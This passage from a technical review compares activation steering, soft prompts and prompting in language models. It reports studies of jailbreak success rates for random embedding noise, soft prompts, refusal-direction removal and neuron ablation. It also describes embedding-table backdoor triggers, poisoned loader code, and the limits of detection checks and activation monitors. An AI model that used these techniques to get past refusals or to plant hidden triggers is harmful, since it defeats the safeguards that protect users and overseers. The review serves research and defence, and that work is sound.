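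The number λ sets the steering strength, and a negative λ pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the vector has 4,096 numbers, as many as a single soft-prompt vector. Computing it takes two forward passes per question and no gradient descent.

Other methods remove a direction instead of adding one. If r is a vector of length 1 that represents refusal, for example, the change is

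h → h − (h · r) · r

The dot product h · r measures how far the activation points along r. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Braun tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours on questions with two possible answers, measuring the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, with and without steering. Many vectors worked on average but pushed the model the wrong way on some questions, and for some behaviours steering had little effect.

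A steering vector is an average, so it can hide variation among the differences it is computed from. Suppose activations had only two numbers. If every question gives the difference (2, 0), the steering vector is (2, 0) and matches each difference exactly. If half of the questions give (2, 3) and the other half (2, −3), the vector is still (2, 0), but its cosine similarity with each difference is only about 0.55. Across the 36 behaviours, steering had larger effects and backfired less often where the differences pointed in similar directions.

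Braun also projected the activations onto the line through the two averages. For easily steered behaviours, the activations for matching and non-matching answers formed separate clusters along this line. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the clusters overlapped, so shifting from one average to the other did not reliably turn one kind of activation into the other.

Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to capture how the model represents some behaviours. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer whichever prompts Braun used. A 2024 study by Tan and others, which Braun builds on, found that behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat tended to be hard to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat too. This suggests that better training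 examples won't make every vector work. Braun's own evidence consists of correlations from one model choosing between two short answers, so it is more useful for predicting failures than for establishing their causes.

### A constant shift and a prompt treat tokens differently

A steering vector shifts the activation of every token it is applied to by the same amount at the chosen layer. A prompt acts through attention in every layer, and the share of attention it receives depends on each token's query, as the attention-mixing formula shows. A prompt can therefore change some tokens' activations a lot and others very little.

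Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this for written prompts. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, meaning that it should flatter the user and agree with them. They then ran the model over the same replies with and without the instruction and subtracted:

Δ(i) = activation of reply token i with the instruction − its activation without the instruction

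A steering vector could reproduce the prompt's effect exactly only if Δ(i) had the same direction and length at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B at layer 16, its length varied a lot from token to token. Other models and instructions gave similar results.

To find out whether this matters for behaviour, they trained a version of steering that sets its own strength at each token:

strength at a token = max(0, w · h + b)

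The vector w and the number b are trained, along with the steering vector itself, to make the model's activations resemble those under the prompt. The test measured how strongly replies showed three traits: being evil, being sycophantic and making things up. More steering usually means a stronger trait but less coherent text, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at the strength where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. These are the average trait scores out of 100:

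| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength set for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
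| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The prompt easily beat the standard mean-difference vector, but the constant strength accounts for only part of the gap in the table. Within one layer, training a constant vector to imitate the prompt, instead of taking a mean difference, added 14 to 29 points. Setting the strength for each token added another 9 to 25. The largest gain came from steering at every layer, where constant vectors did about as well as token-specific ones.

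Heyman and Vandeputte's suggested explanation is that constant shifts don't match a prompt's effect at any given layer, but later layers redistribute them, and the activations end up close to those the prompt produces. The number of layers therefore seems to matter more than the strength at each token, at least for personality traits.

The improved steering methods also depend on prompting, because someone first has to find a prompt that works. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 replies from prompts that encouraged it, discarded those that were incoherent or lacked the trait, and trained the steering on the rest. This filtering may explain how steering trained to imitate prompting could outperform the prompt itself.

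### Instructions and concepts

Steering was less effective than written prompts at making models follow precise instructions. In a test of instructions about the format of a reply, written prompts succeeded between 61.8% and 85.7% of the time across four models. Steering with a constant vector in one layer succeeded between 10.7% and 19.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 6.8% to 11.9% with neither an instruction nor steering. Setting the strength separately for each token raised the success rate of one-layer steering to between 54.9% and 66.1%.

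Some of these instructions include a value, such as the number of sections in the reply. A single vector for "divide the reply into sections" can't specify whether to write two or three, but a written prompt can include the number. Adding token-specific steering to the written instruction raised the success rate to between 83.2% and 93.1%, but it also made the text less coherent, markedly so in one model.

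*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many more ways of controlling a model, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task is to work a given concept into an otherwise good answer. A judge model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question, and the final score is their harmonic mean. If any of the three is 0, the final score is 0, so a reply that talks about the concept but ignores the question gets no credit.

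Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Heyman and Vandeputte later ran their own methods on 500 concepts for each model, with these results alongside the original ones:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature, one layer | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 0.78 | 1.05 |
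| Strength set for each token, all layers | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| Written prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |

Much as with personality traits, single-layer vectors fall far behind the prompt, while steering in all layers comes close to it or slightly exceeds it. On the smaller model, the best steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt but gave noticeably less relevant answers. *AxBench* ranks sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate features, below simple baselines, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform such baselines.

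These prompts were all ordinary text. The best possible soft prompt would at least match them, but a trained one might not, because soft prompts have performed poorly on ordinary tasks in decoder models of this size.

### Two routes to one effect?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompting and steering as two ways of changing the same quantity. They suppose that a model assigns a probability to each way it might behave, for instance as a narcissist or as its usual self. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for one behaviour, while a steering vector changes how likely that behaviour was to begin with. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against, the two simply add up:

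log-odds of the behaviour = b + a · m + γ · N^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting point, m is the strength of the steering vector and N is the number of examples. The other quantities are constants fitted to each behaviour, and α makes each additional example count slightly less than the one before.

In a made-up case with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the behaviour starts at odds of about 1 in 400. Without steering, it takes 36 examples to reach even odds, because the square root of 36 is 6, which offsets b. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples.

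The formula also predicts sudden changes in probability. Raising the log-odds from −6 to −2 increases the probability only from 0.2% to 12%, but raising them by another 4, to 2, increases it to 88%. A little extra steering can therefore have almost no effect on the reply to one prompt but greatly change the reply to another.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, up to 128 written examples and a range of steering strengths. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour. But they fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so it can still predict a particular reply poorly. It assumes that steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the input, and Braun's results show that this can fail badly for single questions, with steering pushing some of them the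 wrong way.

The formula also holds only within limits. Very strong steering stopped having the expected effect, and steering usually worked at just one layer or a few neighbouring ones. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues can't say whether those models represent the behaviour in a more complicated way or whether the method produced bad vectors.

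Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked how complicated a change in activations has to be to reproduce a change of prompt. One of their experiments compares the question "What topic is this text about?" with "What emotion does this text express?" for the same set of stories. They looked for a single rule that turns the activations under the first question into those under the second for every story, and tried increasingly flexible kinds of rule. The simplest is a constant shift, which is what a steering vector applies. An affine map is more flexible:

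h → h · M + c

The matrix M can rotate, stretch and mix the dimensions of the activation, and c is a constant shift. Each rule was fitted on some stories and tested on others.

Across three language models and three models that also process images, the constant shift accounted for the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. But a constant shift s can't alter how two activations x and y relate to each other at the layer where it acts:

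(x + s) − (y + s) = x − y

A happy story and a sad story about work stay exactly as close together as before. When the model is asked about emotion, its activations group the stories by emotion instead of topic, and the affine map was the first rule to reproduce this grouping almost fully.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the model's activation at one layer with the transformed one and let the model finish its answer. The constant shift changed the answers substantially, and each more flexible rule brought them closer to the answers under the second question. A constant shift can have this effect because the layers after it respond differently to different inputs. The results fit the other studies, in which a constant vector could express a trait but struggled with detailed instructions. However, Cheng and Kriegeskorte intervened only at the last token of the prompt, and they state that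 they didn't test soft prompts.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for a suffix of real tokens that brings the model's activations close to those a given steering vector would produce. The suffix almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that makes the model answer in German. For a vector that suppresses refusal, the suffix succeeded when measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but only partly under HarmBench's stricter judge. An input can therefore do much of what a steering vector does, though how much is lost depends on the behaviour. Another version of the method uses free vectors in the suffix instead of real tokens.

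### Dose, side effects and cost

A steering vector has a simple strength control, but a soft prompt has no real equivalent. Its vectors influence the text through softmax and many further layers, so doubling them doesn't double the effect. To get a weaker version, a designer would normally have to train another soft prompt or use fewer training steps.

Choosing a steering strength is hard, though, because a strength that is too weak for one input can ruin the text for another, as Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Distribution Steering*. Their method sets the strength separately for each token and layer. It adds as much of the vector as possible while keeping the activation within the range typical of examples showing the wanted behaviour.

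Adapting the steering strength beat two fixed strengths on all six models, averaged over seven datasets. Compared with the better fixed strength, it raised the steering score from 0.43 to 0.70 on Gemma-2-2B, but only from 0.07 to 0.13 on Qwen2.5-7B. For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score from 0.22 with fixed steering to −0.19. Adapting the strength helps in most cases, but it can't fix a vector that points in a bad direction for that model.

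Steering can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They ran the original and the copy on the same programming requests, then added the average difference in activations to the original model. The steered model gave more harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests unrelated to insecure code. The effect grew with steering strength up to a point, then declined as the text degenerated.

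That vector came from harmful training, so the result doesn't show that every steering vector is dangerous. But Cao and colleagues cite other recent studies in which vectors with a harmless aim, keeping a model to a fixed output format, also made it easier to jailbreak, and even random vectors could weaken refusal. There is much less evidence on soft prompts, since Zhang and colleagues tested refusal with only four of them on one model.

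Steering for a shorter time can limit side effects. Zhu and Zhu propose applying the vector to only a few positions, starting with the last token of the prompt. The tokens generated under steering become part of the text that the model continues, so they can sustain the behaviour after steering stops. This makes steering more like a soft prompt, which also acts from fixed positions and influences the rest of the reply through attention.

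A steering vector needs fairly little data. Braun compared vectors from small samples with one computed from 500 pairs of examples. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, so adding more pairs would hardly have changed the direction. A stable vector can still be ineffective, and the behaviours that were harder to steer also needed more examples before the direction stabilised. Soft prompts have no comparable minimum. Schwinn and colleagues used about 130 requests to fit one that weakened refusal, while soft prompts for ordinary tasks are often trained on thousands of examples.

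Finding a steering vector also takes less compute than training a soft prompt, because a mean difference requires only forward passes and a soft prompt needs gradient descent. The trained all-layer methods lack this advantage. At run time, adding a vector takes one addition for each number in the residual stream, which is negligible, while a soft prompt lengthens the input. But a soft prompt needs no further intervention once it is in place, whereas ordinary steering has to change the activations each time the model produces a token.

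### The October 2026 comparison on harmful requests

Dubey and colleagues compared methods at several depths of the model on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. They used six chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their own method adds random noise to the embeddings of the request and runs the model as usual. It draws fresh noise for each run and uses no gradients. The other five methods were:

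- I-GCG, which uses gradients to choose a suffix of real tokens;
- the soft-prompt attack by Schwinn and colleagues;
- LatentFusion, which blends the activations at one layer with those from a similar but harmless request;
- RefusalCones, which removes a refusal direction from the residual stream;
- NeuroStrike, which switches off neurons associated with refusal and so changes the model's weights.

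Every method and every unmodified model got 20 runs per request. A request counted as broken if at least one run produced a harmful reply. Random noise got more runs where 20 were not enough, so the table gives both results. All figures are percentages of the 100 requests.

| Model | No attack | I-GCG | Soft prompt | LatentFusion | NeuroStrike | RefusalCones | Random noise, 20 runs | Random noise, further runs allowed |
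|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 9 | 87 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 59 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 49 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 68 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 85 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 95 | 70 | 85 | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 48 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 91.3 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 100 |

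These results evidently depend more on how a method changes the activations than on the layer where it intervenes. RefusalCones and LatentFusion both change activations at later layers, yet their averages are almost 33 points apart, with soft prompts in between. RefusalCones did better than soft prompts on four of the six models, most clearly on Llama-3.1-8B.

Random noise needed the extra runs to reach its perfect score. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it had still failed on seven requests after 20 runs, and the hardest took 160. At 20 runs, it was behind soft prompts, RefusalCones and NeuroStrike on that model, though it still had the highest average overall. Dubey and colleagues report that more runs didn't help the other methods, which typically produced the same kind of reply every time.

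Repeated attempts alone can't explain the success of random noise, because the unmodified models also had 20 runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, random noise needed 1.8 runs on average. Any request that doesn't break on the first run needs at least two, so an average of 1.8 means at least 20 of the 100 requests broke on the first run. Without noise, only 8 broke in 20 runs. By the same calculation, at least 29 requests broke on the first run for Phi-4-mini, compared with 16 in 20 runs without noise.

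This seems to conflict with the finding by Miyato and colleagues that random perturbations are much less effective than optimised ones. But they compared perturbations of equal size, whereas an attacker can increase the noise until the model's behaviour changes. The attacker also doesn't need to find the best direction if many different disturbances are enough to prevent a refusal. As the noise increases, the share of harmful replies peaks and then falls because more of the output becomes nonsense.

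SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-7B are poor tests of an attack on refusal because they gave harmful replies to nearly every request without any attack. Leaving them out doesn't change the order of the methods. The averages are then 23% with no attack, 46% for LatentFusion, 66% for I-GCG, 79% for soft prompts, 92% for NeuroStrike, 94% for RefusalCones and 98% for random noise in 20 runs.

Soft prompts reduced the number of broken requests on Mistral-7B from 99 to 70, which needs another explanation. The model was already compliant, so the soft prompts probably damaged its replies, and Dubey and colleagues count nonsense and irrelevant text as not harmful. Every other method except random noise also scored below 99 on this model, but soft prompts scored lowest.

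Poor tuning is another possible reason. Soft prompts fitted to single requests succeeded every time in the main comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, but the same kind succeeded on only 58% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B here. The models, requests and judges differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Dubey and colleagues chose the amount of noise for each model by trying several values on a small sample of requests. If they used one standard configuration for the soft prompts, random noise had an advantage, and soft prompts may be able to do much better than 81%.

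Random noise was also the fastest way to break a single request, usually within a minute. RefusalCones took about ten times as long, but most of that was preparation needed only once per model. After that, each request took about as long as with random noise, so the difference matters much less to someone with many requests.

Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the replies, and the researchers then read every reply it had marked as harmful. But a reply counted as harmful even if it provided only part of what the request asked for or repeated harmful text in a loop. The results therefore measure how often the models stopped refusing, and are weaker evidence of how useful the replies would have been to someone with bad intentions.

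Some of the requests are also borderline. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which random noise succeeded on a particular model and every other method failed. Seven are requests for personal medical plans or investment recommendations, and one is for explicit fiction. Many people would want a model to answer the medical and investment requests with suitable cautions, so these cases are weak evidence about the most dangerous uses.

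Dubey and colleagues also say that only random noise could break two more serious requests, about harassment and mass violence, on any of the models. Their table contradicts this, because soft prompts broke all 100 requests on SmolLM3-3B.

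## Who can reach the embedding layer, and who would notice?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can feed any vectors into its first layer, and nobody else would see it happen. A model on somebody else's server usually accepts only text, so users can't supply vectors directly. But some servers do accept vectors, and images and audio also reach a model as vectors. A downloaded model may already contain altered embeddings.

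### Servers that accept vectors

vLLM is an open-source program for running language models, either on one's own machine or as a server for other users. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, users can supply a matrix of vectors, with one row for each position, instead of text. The server accepts such matrices only if its operator has switched the option on. In the chat interface, vectors can then go before, after or between pieces of text in any message, including the system message that normally holds the operator's instructions.

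Other companies document the same feature. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* shows that in its Dynamo software these requests skip both the tokenizer and the embedding table. For another product, NVIDIA presents the feature as an aid to privacy, since an application can turn sensitive text into vectors before sending it. This protection is limited because ordinary text produces exact rows of the embedding table, and anyone with a copy of the table can match those rows back to tokens.

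An attacker can fit a soft prompt on their own copy of an open-weight model and send the vectors to a server that runs the same weights, so they don't need gradients from the server. If the host has fine-tuned its copy, the soft prompt may work less well.

vLLM's documentation advises operators to enable the option only for trusted users, since a matrix of the wrong shape may crash the program. In November 2025, a more serious problem appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes how a maliciously built tensor (the array of numbers that holds the vectors) could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and possibly let the sender run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. The developers fixed this in version 0.11.1, but the fix was incomplete. According to NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in that project's security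 tracker, concurrent inputs could get around it in some later versions, until 0.26.0.

The flaw was in how the server unpacked the data, so a fully patched server will still pass a soft prompt to the model, as it is designed to. But the advisory gives operators a reason to leave the option off, which also blocks soft prompts sent this way.

### Images and audio

Multimodal models take in images or sound as well as text, so anyone who can upload a file can give them nearly continuous input. In a typical design, an encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector. Another set of weights converts these vectors to the length of a token embedding, and the language model processes them alongside the text. The converted vectors don't have to match any row of the embedding table. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions multimodal encoders as one possible source of the vectors that vLLM accepts.

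An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. Small changes to many of these values can be invisible to a person, and an attacker who has the model's weights can follow the gradient back through the encoder to find which changes matter. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues used this method to alter images so that multimodal models produced text their training was meant to prevent. Automated text attacks were much less reliable at the time.

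An image gives an attacker less freedom than a soft prompt does. Colour values have a fixed range, the encoder can't produce every possible vector, and a service may shrink or compress the picture first. The attacker also needs the weights of both the encoder and the language model to calculate the gradient. For a closed model, the attacker has to build the image on a different model and hope it also works on the closed one. The same limits apply to audio, with sound samples in place of colour values.

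### Why text can't carry a soft prompt

A text interface sends every input through the tokenizer, so only rows of the embedding table can reach the first layer. Someone who wants the effect of a soft prompt has to find real tokens that produce it, and the obvious method is to replace each vector in the prompt with the token whose embedding is nearest.

This usually moves the vectors a long way. If a soft-prompt vector and its nearest token have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, roughly the median in most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the distance between them is

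√(2 − 2 · 0.3) ≈ 1.18 times that length

so the rounding moves the vector by more than its own length. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, state that the rounded prompt is gibberish and loses the whole gain in performance.

Another option is to round during the search. A method called PEZ keeps a free vector but gives the model the nearest token at every step, then uses the gradient at that token to adjust the free vector. Patel and colleagues tried it with T5-small on yes/no questions about short passages. The best soft prompts reached 62%, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as no prompt. But the two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model answered "yes" to everything with the soft prompt and "no" to everything without it, so the soft prompt may have learned nothing about the passages.

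A text interface stops attackers from entering vectors directly, but they can still search over real tokens, as GCG does. They can also use a model under a soft prompt to write text attacks, as Schwinn and colleagues did.

### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

The simplest way for a defender to investigate what a soft prompt does is to list the real tokens nearest to each vector. Lester and colleagues did this for their T5 prompts and found that the five nearest tokens were often related, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors showed no such pattern. The task's possible answers also appeared among the neighbours, even when training had started from random numbers, so the prompts seem to have stored them.

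The nearest tokens also sometimes reflected the subject of the training data. Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions of which about a fifth are about nature or science, often lay near "science", "technology" and "engineering". But the nearest tokens made little sense when read in order, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same ones.

A soft prompt can also be made to give a false reading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for one task while keeping them close to an unrelated text of the same length. They chose the soft prompt P to

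minimise task loss(P) + γ · ‖P − embeddings of the chosen text‖² / L

where L is the number of vectors and γ sets how much closeness counts. With GPT-2 Large, they tried 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences, on each of five classification tasks. On film reviews, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. The worst result was on sorting questions by the type of answer they need, where accuracy fell from 88% to 86% and the overlap was 86%. A soft prompt that judges film reviews correctly can therefore read like an instruction to reverse the judgement.

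The disguise was easier with larger models and harder with very short prompts. With only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60% for prompts that remained accurate. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a malicious soft prompt behind a harmless reading. They tested only classification, so it is unknown how well this would work for a soft prompt that suppresses refusal.

Training prompts to be readable can also reduce accuracy. Patel and colleagues used a method that searches over real tokens and rewarded it for low perplexity, or predictable text. On film reviews, five-token prompts reached 81% accuracy without the reward and 71% with a small one. The prompt found with the reward, "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", was no clearer than the one found without it, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". When predictability was the only goal, the search produced mostly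 repeated words, and accuracy fell to chance level, 50%. Perplexity is evidently a poor measure of whether a person can understand a prompt.

More recent methods have a language model describe the vectors. InSPEcT (Ramati and others, 2024) copies a soft prompt's activations from one layer to another while the same model processes a request for a description. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found that most pairs of layers gave nonsense. Trying all 1,024 pairs in a 32-layer model took them about 25 minutes per task.

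Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a translator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that takes a soft prompt and writes a description of it. They made 5,500 small classification datasets, trained a 20-vector soft prompt on each, and taught the translator to name each dataset's five categories. On unseen soft prompts, the translator found 80% of the categories on average. InSPEcT found none, although Kongsomjit and colleagues only had the resources to tune its layers on part of the data.

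The translator also adds things that aren't there. For a soft prompt that sorts news into world, sports, business and technology, it named all four topics but also listed contracts, agreements, deals and real estate. A second translator, trained on more varied tasks, wrote full instructions, which kept an average of 32% of the soft prompt's performance when used as ordinary prompts.

That shows the descriptions contain real information about the task, but it isn't enough for a safety check, because a description could leave out the part that matters. The translator learned from soft prompts for ordinary tasks, paired with honest descriptions. A soft prompt built to mislead it, like those of Khashabi and colleagues, would be a much harder test.

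### Downloaded models with altered embeddings

Someone who downloads a model can be harmed by a change to its embeddings without handling a soft prompt. Many people download models from third parties, often in quantised versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, point out that one user's quantised version of Llama 2 had about 248,000 downloads in a period when the original had 1.4 million.

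In the attack, the attacker first trains a single vector by ordinary prompt tuning. The attacker then edits the model file, replacing the embedding table's row for a real token, the trigger, with this vector. Whenever the trigger appears in a prompt, the usual tokenization and look-up insert the soft prompt. The attacker can choose the trigger after the optimisation, and can also add a new token to the vocabulary for it. Anyone who can type the trigger can then use the soft prompt, even through a text interface.

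Ten examples were enough to fit the vector in the main experiments. With the trigger present, each model answered between 60 and 96 of 100 harmful requests. Other vectors made the models repeat a fixed false statement almost every time, answer in the style of a pirate, or reveal a system prompt. Yang and colleagues also suggest benign uses, such as a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise their own model.

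The altered models scored exactly the same as the originals on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, because a prompt without the trigger selects only unaltered rows. Some models, however, use the same table for input and output. In those models, changing a row would also change how likely the model is to produce that token, so its behavior in normal use might change.

Yang and colleagues describe the model's weights as unchanged, but they count the embedding table separately. For Llama-2-7B, the attack replaces 4,096 of about 7 billion numbers, so the model file changes even though the rest of the network is intact.

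The same technique has a constructive use. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only its embedding, to give people a name for a concept that existing words don't capture. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) develops the method and places the new word in ordinary requests for a certain kind of answer. Here too, the model's output is unchanged when nobody uses the word.

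*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alters the code that comes with the model so that it changes the embedding layer's output before the next layer receives it. The weights, including the embedding table, and the text of the prompt stay intact. The code changes a single number in the embedding of the most dangerous word in a request. As this change grows, the model first refuses, then may give a harmful answer, and eventually misunderstands the request, in one example mistaking "torture" for "turtle".

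The attacker has to find a suitable change for each request in advance and store it in a list. The code acts only when the user's request matches an entry, so it should leave harmless requests alone. Yuan and colleagues claim that it does, but they report no measurements of normal use.

They tested 150 harmful requests on six open-weight models and report an average success rate of 96.43%. That rate is based on repeated tries, about 42 per request on average, with the model choosing its words at random. When the model always chose the most probable word, the rate was 77.72%. The second figure better estimates the effect of the embedding change, because random choice alone can sometimes produce a harmful reply, and the experiment didn't test unchanged embeddings with as many tries. In five of the six models, the successful changes were also smaller on average with random choice, which suggests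 that some of the successes were due to chance.

The way Yuan and colleagues counted successes may also inflate both figures. Their search stopped as soon as a set of classifiers labelled a reply harmful, and the same classifiers decided whether the attack had succeeded. Any harmless reply that the classifiers mislabelled would therefore end the search and count as a success.

### What a defender could detect

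The table compares six checks. "Tested" means an experiment measured something close to the entry, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the intervention and the check work. The soft-prompt column also covers embedding perturbations.

| Check | Soft prompt | Prefix | Later-layer vector | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text logs | No, the vectors have no text (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No, apart from a trigger word in the prompt (inferred) |
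| Perplexity filters on the prompt | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only an odd trigger word: 99% of one trigger removed, as little as 3% of ordinary-looking ones (tested by Yang and colleagues) |
| File hashes | Not if it arrives with a request; yes if it is in a checked file (inferred) | Same as for a soft prompt (inferred) | Same as for a soft prompt (inferred) | Yes, given a trusted original (inferred) |
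| Embedding size and distance to real tokens | Often, but a soft prompt can stay close to chosen words (closeness tested by Khashabi and colleagues; detection inferred) | No, it bypasses the input embeddings (inferred) | No (inferred) | No, except by comparing the embedding table with the original (inferred) |
| Activation monitors | Possibly (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | Possibly, if the monitor reads that layer or a later one (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) |
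| Output classifiers | Yes, if the reply is recognisably harmful (partly tested by Yuan and colleagues) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) |

An attacker with an open-weight model on their own machine will not run any of these checks, so the table matters mainly to people who host models for others or download them from others.

A host could store a soft prompt's vectors, but they are hard to use as evidence. Twenty vectors for Llama-2-7B contain 81,920 numbers, and the methods for interpreting them are unreliable. Images are easier to store and inspect, although a small change to the pixels may not be visible.

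The perplexity result depends on the trigger. The filter removes words that make a prompt less predictable, so it caught a rare character almost every time but usually missed an ordinary word of thanks. An ordinary word is riskier for the attacker, though, because other users will type it by accident, set off the altered behaviour and perhaps report it.

A file hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Yuan and colleagues recommend hash checks against their attack, but checking only the weights would miss it because the attack alters the code. The check has to cover every file the model loads and compare each hash with that of the original file. A quantised or fine-tuned version legitimately differs from the developer's release, so its hash can't show whether somebody also replaced an embedding. Users of these versions have to trust whoever published them.

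Distance checks have a similar problem with an altered table. If the check uses the table in the downloaded model, the trigger's vector matches its own row exactly and passes. The defender has to compare the table with the original. A single row that has moved far more than the others would then stand out, even after quantisation.

The operator of a server that accepts vectors could reject any that are too far from a real token, but this would also block most useful soft prompts and any vectors from an image encoder. If the operator allows only exact rows of the embedding matrix, the server might as well accept text. A looser limit could let through disguised soft prompts and small perturbations such as those of Saglam and Kalogerias, which always decoded to the original words.

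Yuan and colleagues suggest mapping each altered embedding back to its nearest token, which would restore the original prompt, but they didn't test this. A size check might be enough in some cases. They describe their changes as small, but several of those they report seem far larger than the usual values in an embedding table.

An activation monitor reads a model's hidden states as it runs and flags certain patterns. Soft prompts, prefixes and later-layer vectors all act by changing those states, so a monitor could in principle detect any of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a prefix moved the activations much further from their original state than LoRA did, which suggests that a prefix might be easier to notice. Those measurements didn't test a monitor, though, and an unusual but harmless request can also cause a large change in activations. An attacker who can optimise vectors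 freely may be able to find ones that a monitor doesn't flag.

Output classifiers have the advantage of not depending on how a harmful reply was produced. Yuan and colleagues used them on replies to altered embeddings, but they counted a reply as a success only if the classifiers flagged it, so the experiment can't show how many harmful replies the classifiers missed. The classifiers also disagreed with each other. When the request was for tips on manipulating slot machines, one often labelled replies harmful that another labelled safe. A classifier trained to find dangerous content may also miss other harms, such as false information. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the trigger made a model include a false election result in an otherwise ordinary answer, which would be hard to catch without checking the facts.

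## Can a model be protected against such interventions, or by them?

Developers can train a model to keep refusing when someone slightly changes its input embeddings, and this also makes many text attacks less successful. It hasn't stopped attackers who can change the embeddings as much as they like. Soft prompts can also protect a model, but only while they stay in place, so they are much more useful to a company that runs its own server than to one that publishes weights.

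### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is still learning. Miyato and colleagues used it on text classifiers, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted it to chat models. Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a harmful reply y⁻ and a safe reply y⁺. Training repeats two steps:

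1. Hold the weights fixed and look for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply most probable, without moving any token's embedding further than a set distance ε.
2. Keep that perturbation and adjust the weights so that the safe reply becomes more probable and the harmful one less probable.

With E(x) as the embedded request and θ as the weights, the steps are

δ* = the δ that maximises log Pr_θ(y⁻ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δ(i)‖ ≤ ε for every token i

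choose θ to minimise −log Pr_θ(y⁺ | E(x) + δ*) + log Pr_θ(y⁻ | E(x) + δ*)

Each round computes new perturbations against the updated weights, so the model can't get by with memorising old attacks.

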